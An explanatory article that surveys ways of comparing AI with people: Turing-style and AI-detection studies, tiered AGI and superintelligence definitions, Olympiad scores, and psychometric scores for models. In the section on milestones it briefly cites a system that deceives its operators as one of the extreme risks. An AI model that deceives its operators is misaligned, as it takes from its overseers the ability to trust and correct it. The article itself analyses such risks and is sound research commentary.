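*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could identify the machine in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI text, was right in 89%. Two general-purpose language models also did better than the interrogators, Claude Opus 4.6 with 78% and GPT-5.5 with 76%. The conversations therefore contained information that the interrogators did not use and that was enough to identify the machine in almost nine out of ten pairs.

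The persona prompt also made the language-model judges less accurate. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%, while people fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a persona alters what a model writes about more than it alters the statistics of its word choices. But GPTZero, which recognises the output of language models, was right only 59% of the time about Eliza, which isn't one. Both language-model judges caught Eliza every time. Hager and colleagues also caution that the best AI judges came out after the models they were judging, and might have been trained on those models' writing.

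Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond pass or fail* (October 2026), with many more judges. Each of 3,824 people read a short story involving something like a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Some had to pick the human answer and others the AI's. A simple statistical model that used twelve features of the text, including length, punctuation and typos, distinguished human answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time and from GPT-5's about 93%.

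The differences between human and AI answers had shrunk only a little, but people became much worse at seeing them. On a scale where 0 is guessing, their ability to pick out the human answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 as the judge. People still relied on length, which had worked against GPT-4 because its answers were long. GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's, and the clues were now its denser punctuation and lack of typos. Frequent chatbot users didn't rely on length when they had to pick the AI's answer, so outdated ideas about AI may be part of the problem.

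GPT-5 was worse than people at explaining its verdicts. For example, it reported treating detail as a sign of AI, but its choices showed that it treated detail as a sign of a human. The judges in this experiment read single answers and could not ask questions, and nobody had told the models to imitate people. The 93% figure is therefore weak evidence about chats with a model that is playing a character, and Hager and colleagues' results are better evidence about them.

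### Imitating a particular person

A machine that can pass for a stranger might still fail to pass for someone the judge knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this with a system that impersonated the lead author. They built it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since retired, and gave it his autobiography, his personality test results and 434,085 messages from his chats. Twenty of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that any player was an AI. They discussed set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and were not allowed to quiz each other about shared memories.

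In ten rounds, the judge chose between the machine and a human friend who was also pretending to be the author, and picked the machine seven times. In twenty rounds the machine faced the author himself, and the judges picked him thirteen times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both as only suggestive. The machine was picked over the author 35% of the time, almost the same rate as GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt. Over 141 games, GPT-4.5's rate was low enough to show that people could tell the difference, but twenty games are too few to show whether they could here. The task is also hard without any AI, since judges in earlier games between people identified the right friend in only 17 of 30.

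The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Many thought the machine overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and saying "Yo bruh" three times. One became suspicious because the machine did not react to being called incompetent, when the real author would have pushed back. That may be partly because the machine was prompted to stay on topic.

### Versions that machines still fail

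Machines fail most clearly in speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collected 2,968 judgments from 397 listeners. Listeners took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, and real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The main problem was how the systems spoke, since they scored close to people on logic and on remembering the conversation. Their rhythm was too regular and their emotion unconvincing, they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath, and they agreed with everything too enthusiastically.

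Turing's game is typed, so a machine that fails this spoken test could still pass his. But people would recognize it as a machine more easily over the telephone than in typed conversation. Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, and newer voice systems may do better.

Nine off-the-shelf AI models were worse than people at judging speech, averaging 45% accuracy compared with 73%, and several of them labelled almost everything human. A model that Li and colleagues trained on people's ratings of 18 features, such as stress and intonation, reached 96%. Familiarity with AI helped human listeners, unlike in Jones and Bergen's text chats. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and those least familiar 64%.

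In a small trial, people could also often tell machines from humans in group chat. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into rooms of four for three-minute chats, then asked everyone, including the agents, who was human. People were 72% accurate and the agents 47%. People's messages averaged about five words, less than a third the length of the agents' messages, and contained more spelling mistakes. The agents ran on small open models, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

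Judges with special knowledge are harder to deceive. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another test in which systems imitating a particular person failed with that person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Segersven and Henttonen write that in an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model had mastered the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

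Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions of their test. Conversations could last for hours, and interrogators could be experts in AI or psychology, earn money for correct verdicts, or practise with feedback. None of the interrogators in their study had any of these advantages or had prepared as thoroughly as French's interrogator would.

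## How do tiered definitions decide that AI is human-level or superhuman?

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, considered the Turing test insufficient to define AGI because language models already passed some versions of it. Their levels compare what a machine can do with what people can do, however the machine does it, and mark stages on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. They rate each system separately on how well it performs and how broad its abilities are.

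### Google DeepMind's levels

The performance ratings use percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than about 90 in 100 people in the comparison group. Above the lowest AI level, that group is adults who have the skill being tested. For example, examiners would compare a machine's English writing only with writing by people literate and fluent in English. The breadth rating is either narrow, for a system that does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, or general, for one that does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

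| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples in 2023 | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | People doing tasks through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
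| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games), Stockfish (chess) | None; a general system here would be "artificial superintelligence" |

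In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of the time were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. That made the models Emerging AGI overall. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by "AGI".

"Levels of AGI" calls its ratings approximate, and at least one seems to conflict with its thresholds. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system's pictures were better than most people could draw. That comparison includes people who cannot draw, whereas the Expert level requires a system to beat 90% of those who can. The paper adds that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users did not know how to write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

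The upper thresholds are also hard to check. In a sample of 100 skilled adults, one person's result can decide whether a system is Exceptional. To show that a system outperforms 100% of humans, examiners have to find the best human. That is possible in chess, which has a world champion, but for most kinds of work nobody knows who the best person is.

The levels help sort out disagreements about the word "AGI". In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models already were AGI. Morris and colleagues place the definition behind that claim at Emerging AGI, and the one in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work, at Exceptional AGI. Two people can therefore agree about what a machine can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, because they apply the term to different levels. The charter's placement is debatable, because if its phrase "outperform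 humans" means outperforming a typical worker rather than nearly every worker, the charter describes something closer to Competent AGI.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 AI is a tool for routine parts of a task, at level 2 a consultant that a person can call on, and at level 3 a collaborator on equal terms. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is an agent that works alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving examiner would want the candidate to drive even if the car could drive itself.

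*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from ability more sharply and treats autonomy as a design decision. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Developers could have the same agent handle this request at any of five levels of autonomy by changing the user's role, so a high level of autonomy is not evidence of high ability.

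### How many tasks are enough?

To rate a general system, examiners have to combine its results on many tasks. Morris and colleagues require it to reach the threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, so the rating depends heavily on what counts as "most".

Suppose examiners test a system on five tasks. Compared with skilled adults, it reaches the 99th percentile in translation, programming and mathematics, the 92nd in essay writing, and only the 10th in learning an unfamiliar game from its rules.

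| Rule | Percentile that decides | Level |
|---|---:|---|
| More than half the tasks (three of five) | 99 | Exceptional |
| At least 80% of the tasks (four of five) | 92 | Expert |
| Average of all five | 79.8 | Competent |
| Every task | 10 | Emerging |

The same results put the system on four different levels, depending on the rule. For every rule except the average, the examiners list the results from best to worst and use the third, fourth or fifth. An average lets strong results make up for a weak one. If the system could not learn the game and scored 0, its average would fall only to 77.8, and it would still be Competent.

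The choice of tasks can matter as much as the rule. Suppose the examiners think learning deserves more attention and test it with a game, a language and an unfamiliar computer program, bringing the total to seven tasks. If the system is at the 10th percentile in all three, the same system drops from Exceptional to Expert under the "more than half" rule and from Expert to Emerging under the 80% rule.

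Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. But they also write that a system which passes "the majority" of a future benchmark can count as having reached that level for practical purposes, and that examiners need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot to show that it has not reached a level. The system in the example is Exceptional by the majority standard but might not even be Competent by the second, because most people can learn a new game.

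Tiered definitions leave open whether some tasks should be required. If learning is required, the system in the example might not count as general at all, however well it translates.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter scheme that gives a definite answer. It groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and requires a system to reach a threshold in every family. The system's score in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in it, so one badly designed set could lower the system's rating by several levels.

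Morris and colleagues did not build a benchmark for their levels. They thought nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do, so they recommended a "living" benchmark to which people keep adding tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites the endless list of tasks as a reason to reject definitions based on performance, and favors measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. Examiners would still have to choose those tasks. Morris and colleagues expect that, after enough testing, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That seems right for someone deciding whether to use the system, but it does not settle how much testing is enough.

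### Degrees of generality

With only two categories for breadth, very different systems end up together. Stockfish plays chess, while AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, yet both are Superhuman Narrow AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels, above a zero level for systems that cannot do anything:

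| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Work across domains that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity |
| G.4 | Work across the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task in every domain |

On this scale, Stockfish would presumably be G.1 and AlphaZero G.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves rate AlphaGo as G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5, the late-2022 chatbot, as G.3. Their top two levels name "most" and "all" separately, so people no longer have to argue about which one "general" means.

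Their scale has no percentiles. An agent has to "master" a task or operate "successfully" in a domain, but they do not say how well it must perform to meet either standard. ChatGPT-3.5 reached G.3 even though they said people had to check its facts. The scale therefore works better as a replacement for DeepMind's two categories of breadth than for its performance levels. Someone who used both could describe Stockfish as Superhuman at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5 as Emerging at G.3, which is more informative than either rating alone.

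Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate autonomy separately, and they rate AlphaGo higher than ChatGPT-3.5, even though ChatGPT-3.5 is the broader system. AlphaGo selects and plays its moves without supervision, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to start each task and check the result.

### From AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a later Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler scheme that extends to much higher levels of ability. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with the earlier Competent level, but that level differs slightly because it requires a system to match the median *skilled* adult. The median human cannot read Finnish or write a computer program, so a system that could do neither would match the median human at both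 tasks but fall far short of the median skilled adult.

Genewein and colleagues also accept that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. They think today's models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so the remaining work is to improve the weak abilities. Under the "every task" rule, the system in the earlier example becomes Competent, and therefore "human-level", when its ability to learn games rises from the 10th percentile to the 50th. By then it has long been better than 99% of skilled adults at translation, programming and mathematics. "Human-level" in this sense describes the weakest abilities that count and gives little idea of the system's overall ability.

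By their definition, a superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts, not just every individual, on virtually all tasks. They imagine, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

The definition specifies the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Ten years with 2010 technology would not be long enough to build one.

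Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They rejected this definition partly because people might conclude that humans would be obsolete, even though humans would still have to decide which results were worth having.

Genewein and colleagues leave a wide gap between their two tiers. They acknowledge that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they do not name it. The Expert and Exceptional AGI levels defined by Morris and colleagues both fall in this gap. Morris and colleagues' top level might too, since a machine that beats any single person at everything could still lose to a well-organised team of ten thousand. The same company has published both definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system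 could meet one and fail the other. Genewein and colleagues do not insist on exact boundaries because they think of intelligence as a continuum, following a mathematical measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that does not refer to people. That is reasonable in a paper about how AI might develop after AGI, but it would not help someone decide whether a particular system had reached a given tier.

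### Above the best human

A percentile is the share of people a system beats, so it stops rising once the system beats everyone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* illustrates this with Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history. The best programs are far stronger than Carlsen, and writing one that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. A program slightly better than Carlsen and a program that never makes a mistake would both outperform 100% of humans, so both would count as Superhuman. Chess programmers can rank the two by having them play each other, but that doesn't measure either program against people.

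Exams are also limited by their maximum score. When several systems score at or near it, the exam can no longer separate them, which researchers call a ceiling effect. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, went from a hard test for AI to one with a ceiling effect in two years. In 2024 a Google system took two to three days to solve four of the problems. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), while five human contestants got full marks.

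In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had scored 100% at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The contestants were a highly selected group, drawn from 117 national teams (MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO*, 2026), but they were teenagers, not skilled adults. The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and they had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that nobody was allowed to help its model and that the Olympiad's organisers graded the answers.

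The level these scores earn depends on how examiners count ties. A perfect score beats 659 of the 666 contestants, or 98.9%, which is just short of the Exceptional level. If each tie counts as half a win, the figure rises to 99.5% and the systems are Exceptional. Under either method, they cannot be Superhuman on this exam because nobody can outperform a student with full marks, so a machine that could solve far harder problems would get the same rating.

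The exam also can't show which of the two systems is better. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four more models and reported that each scored 42. The Olympiad's organisers did not grade those answers, but if the scores are right, at least six systems are tied for first place.

Harder problems would separate the machines again, but their percentiles relative to people might not show the difference. If no human can solve any of the problems, a system that solves one has the same percentile as a system that solves them all. Some of the superhuman abilities that Morris and colleagues give as examples, such as communicating with animals, have this problem. A machine that correctly understood one whale call in a hundred might outperform every human even though it would still be bad at understanding whales.

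Genewein and colleagues extend the human scale upwards by comparing a superintelligence with groups of experts. But nobody will assemble tens of thousands of experts for ten years to provide a score. An open research problem may be the nearest practical substitute, since a whole field may already have spent years failing to solve it. Genewein and colleagues mention one such AI result, an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Such a proof is better evidence of ability beyond the best individuals than a perfect Olympiad score, but it covers one problem, and their definition requires superiority at virtually all tasks.

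### Milestones for communication

The levels can be useful even if they do not measure ability precisely. Morris (2024), in *Levels of AGI*, a summary for general readers, says that 100 experts would give 100 different definitions of AGI, and that shared terms would help researchers and policymakers discuss progress and risks. On this view the levels are milestones, which do not have to show how far past them a system has gone. Morris and colleagues also link the levels to particular risks. For example, they expect Expert AGI to displace many workers, and they place many of the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators, at the two highest levels. A government preparing for job losses needs to know whether AI has reached the Expert level much more than it needs to know which of two superhuman chess programs is stronger.

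This is a good answer to the ceiling effect, but it doesn't clarify what "most tasks" means. People who use a milestone need to agree roughly on when a system has reached it, and the system in the earlier example could be at any of four milestones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have given up on precise agreement. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected people to disagree about even the year it arrives.

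Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on the standard levels of driving automation because those had made self-driving cars easier to discuss. But the driving levels describe how a person and a car divide the work, from level 0, where the person does all the driving, to higher levels, where the car does more of it. They don't specify what share of drivers the car outperforms. This makes them a better precedent for the autonomy scale, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt them for that purpose. The success of the driving levels is weaker evidence that percentile levels will work as well.

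The level names need measurements behind them even when they are used only for communication. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, called the levels a "first step" and said that a lack of empirical grounding still makes it hard for researchers to communicate progress.

As a partial remedy, Morris and colleagues had suggested that developers publish the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks. The system in the example would be rated Exceptional for translation, programming and mathematics, Expert for essays and Emerging for learning games. Developers could report this without first settling what "most" means, and a firm that needed a system to learn unfamiliar software would know to be careful.

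## Can tests of human mental abilities score a machine?

A profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses depends on which abilities the examiners list. Psychologists have compiled such lists for more than a century. Two groups of AI researchers have borrowed from these lists, one to give machines a single score and the other to compare machines with people on each ability.

### How psychologists arrive at a list of abilities

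Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, sorts them mainly by factor analysis. If a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding, those who know many words will usually know many facts, and those who can rotate shapes in their heads can usually predict how a sheet of paper will fold. Vocabulary and mental rotation scores will also go together, but less closely. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern. Here it would probably find one factor for the two knowledge tests and another for the two shape tests. The method uses only the scores, so psychologists have to name each factor by looking at the tests linked to it.

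Boring noted that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman had already inferred a general factor, *g*, from this tendency in 1904. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), he believed that *g* measured a core ability that plays a role in almost every mental task. The correlations between test scores do not by themselves show that such an ability exists.

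The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges these findings in three layers. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch, reading and mathematics, from a version by Kevin McGrew, who combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) describes the broad abilities as "correlated but separable".

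### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, turned CHC theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. These are based on the theory's broad abilities but exclude physical ones such as touch. A system that can do everything in the test scores 100% and counts as an AGI.

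In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the chance that one of several dice shows a six | 4% | 10% |
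| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a novel draft from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0% | 4% |
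| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading the instruction | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has smaller parts with their own weights. GPT-5's 7% for reasoning, for example, comes from full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, and half marks for induction. It scored zero for adapting to an unstated rule. Its 4% for retrieval comes entirely from producing ideas fluently, and it scored zero for avoiding hallucinations. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the hallucination test with a question about a South African campaign that Napoleon never fought.

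GPT-5's total of 57% does not mean that it was a little more than half as intelligent as an educated adult. Each ability can add at most 10% to the total, so GPT-5's mathematics, which Hendrycks and colleagues call exceptional, earns no more than an adult's competent mathematics would. A score of 100% is also a higher standard than the definition suggests, because Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every tested area rather than someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score less.

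Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a model and judge the results. Examiners can therefore replace questions that a model has seen in training. However, two examiners can give the same model different scores, a disadvantage that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, relied on the published scores for those two models. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and is a poor guide to AI in late 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in an annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in a year.

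### When one ability is zero

GPT-5's zero for memory storage lowers its total by only ten points, and its full marks for mathematics make up for them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest parts, but a plain average does not reflect that limit.

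Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten scores but combines them with a generalized mean, which can penalize imbalance. For *n* scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak abilities even more. Fourati's final score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

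Take two systems with four abilities each. One scores 60% on everything, and the other scores 100%, 100%, 30% and 10%.

| | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain average (*p* = 1) | 60% | 60% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 60% | 51% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 60% | 42% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 60% | 26% |
| Fourati's score | 60% | 42% |

By this method GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati gives GPT-5's plain average as 58%, one percentage point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues do, but this makes little difference.

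GPT-5's final score of 24% depends partly on an arbitrary choice about how the formula treats zeros. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero however good the other nine scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. If the replacement were one in a hundred, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%, and its final score about 36% instead of 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues awarded whole percentage points, so their zero for storing memories could mean that GPT-5 had a hundredth of an adult's ability or a millionth.

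The geometric mean is also sensitive to improvements in the weakest ability. Fourati simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its plain average is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean is about 55%, compared with 16% for GPT-5. Such a large increase is appropriate if memory really was what held GPT-5 back. But the formula assumes that the weakest ability always holds a model back, so it would give the same increase to a model whose reaction-time score rose from zero.

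Fourati defends the stricter score by pointing out that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, which was 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence because a percentage on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the puzzles are, and easier ones would have matched the plain average instead. A better argument is that a system with no lasting memory will fail at work that takes weeks, however good its mathematics is. But that supports publishing the ten scores at least as much as it supports a new way to combine them.

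### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework lists ten "faculties" and does not combine them into a total score. Burnell and colleagues based the list on psychology and neuroscience more broadly, not only on correlations between test scores. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

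The proposed testing has three stages. First, examiners give the system many tasks for each mental faculty, in varied formats. They keep the questions private and have outsiders check the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. Finally, the examiners calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting cognitive profile should also show how uncertain each estimate is.

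Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world work, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 450* that a machine that fully outperformed people on all ten faculties might really be a superintelligence. Whether it would be one depends on how far it outperformed them, since beating individual adults is a much lower standard than beating large groups of experts.

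DeepMind's framework measures what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. This matters most for memory. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but Burnell and colleagues say these mechanisms are specific to humans, so they ask only how well a system keeps track of information over time. Hendrycks and colleagues score working memory, storage and retrieval separately. They call rereading a very long record of past work a "contortion" that hides a lack of real storage, and they take a similar view of using a search engine to avoid factual errors. A model that keeps good notes and consults them could therefore score well on memory in DeepMind's framework and poorly on storage in the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues.

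Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind want to test the whole system, including its harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. But if a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history would instead measure its ability to search. The researchers call such issues "thorny" and leave them to the designers of each test.

They also admit that a human list may not suit a machine, because some parts of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to AI, and AI systems are likely to have processes that people lack. Some AI systems already perceive with lidar, which measures distance using laser light, and language models take in text directly, without seeing or touching it. Burnell and colleagues leave processing speed out of their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues' test gives speed as much weight as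 reasoning, and its speed tasks include drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

### What the competition produced

The profiles in DeepMind's paper describe hypothetical systems because half of the faculties lacked good tests. To find such tests, Google DeepMind ran a competition in March and April 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. The competition, which Burnell and colleagues announced, offered $200,000 for new benchmarks of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants could test their benchmarks on leading models. In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant describes submitting an "Optimizer Benchmark" for executive functions.

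The results came out on June 1. One of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognize their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI had obviously written another winning entry, but it doesn't examine that entry. It is an opinion piece that ends by recommending software products. Even if an AI did write the entry, the benchmark could be valid. It matters more whether the winning tests measure the faculties they are named after, and winning a prize doesn't show that they do.

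In November 2026, Google launched another benchmark and another Kaggle contest, announced in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026). The benchmark uses 544 prompts to test how reliable language models are, a much narrower aim than profiling ten faculties.

### Do AI scores group as human scores do?

Psychologists identified the CHC abilities from patterns in people's test scores. Nobody can assume that the same patterns hold for machines. Boring gave a similar warning about maze tests for rats.

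Researchers can check this by running factor analysis on AI models, treating each model as if it were a person. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this in 2024 with public benchmark results. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they expected separate CHC factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Instead they found one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, and a second that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

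Later studies found a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

This factor may simply reflect the enormous differences in size, age and training among the models in these samples, rather than a machine equivalent of *g*. Newer, larger models tend to be better at everything, and in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, newer models tended to have higher general scores. If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged five to fifteen, they would also find a strong general factor, largely because older children do better on every test. The factor also depends on which tests are used. *A Neuropsychologically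 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes its result as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) avoided this second problem by using 13 tasks that psychologists designed for people. They converted the tasks to text and gave them to 54 openly available models. Psychologists had developed each task to study one of five abilities: working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning or metacognition.

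In their main test, Hou and colleagues set aside one family of related models and predicted its score on each task from its general performance on the other twelve. They then added its scores on the other tasks in the same group as predictors. If working memory is a distinct ability in these models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should improve the prediction for the third. Adding the group scores improved predictions by only 3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. When they tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

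To check that their test could detect a real pattern, they also simulated models whose scores grouped about as strongly as people's do. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the random groupings matched the psychologists'. This suggests that they would have noticed grouping as strong as people's. The average improvement in prediction was much less sensitive, detecting the grouping in only 26 simulations.

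The direct comparison with people is less conclusive. Among 345 people who did five of the tasks, the correlation between scores was 0.16 higher for tasks in the same group than for tasks in different groups. Among the models the difference was −0.02, but the gap between these two figures is uncertain enough that it could be zero. Hou and colleagues also did not test the CHC abilities themselves or any of the leading closed models, and none of the people took the text versions. Their study is good evidence that examiners should not assume human groupings in a machine, but it does not show that machines have no groupings of their own.

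### Same test, different ability

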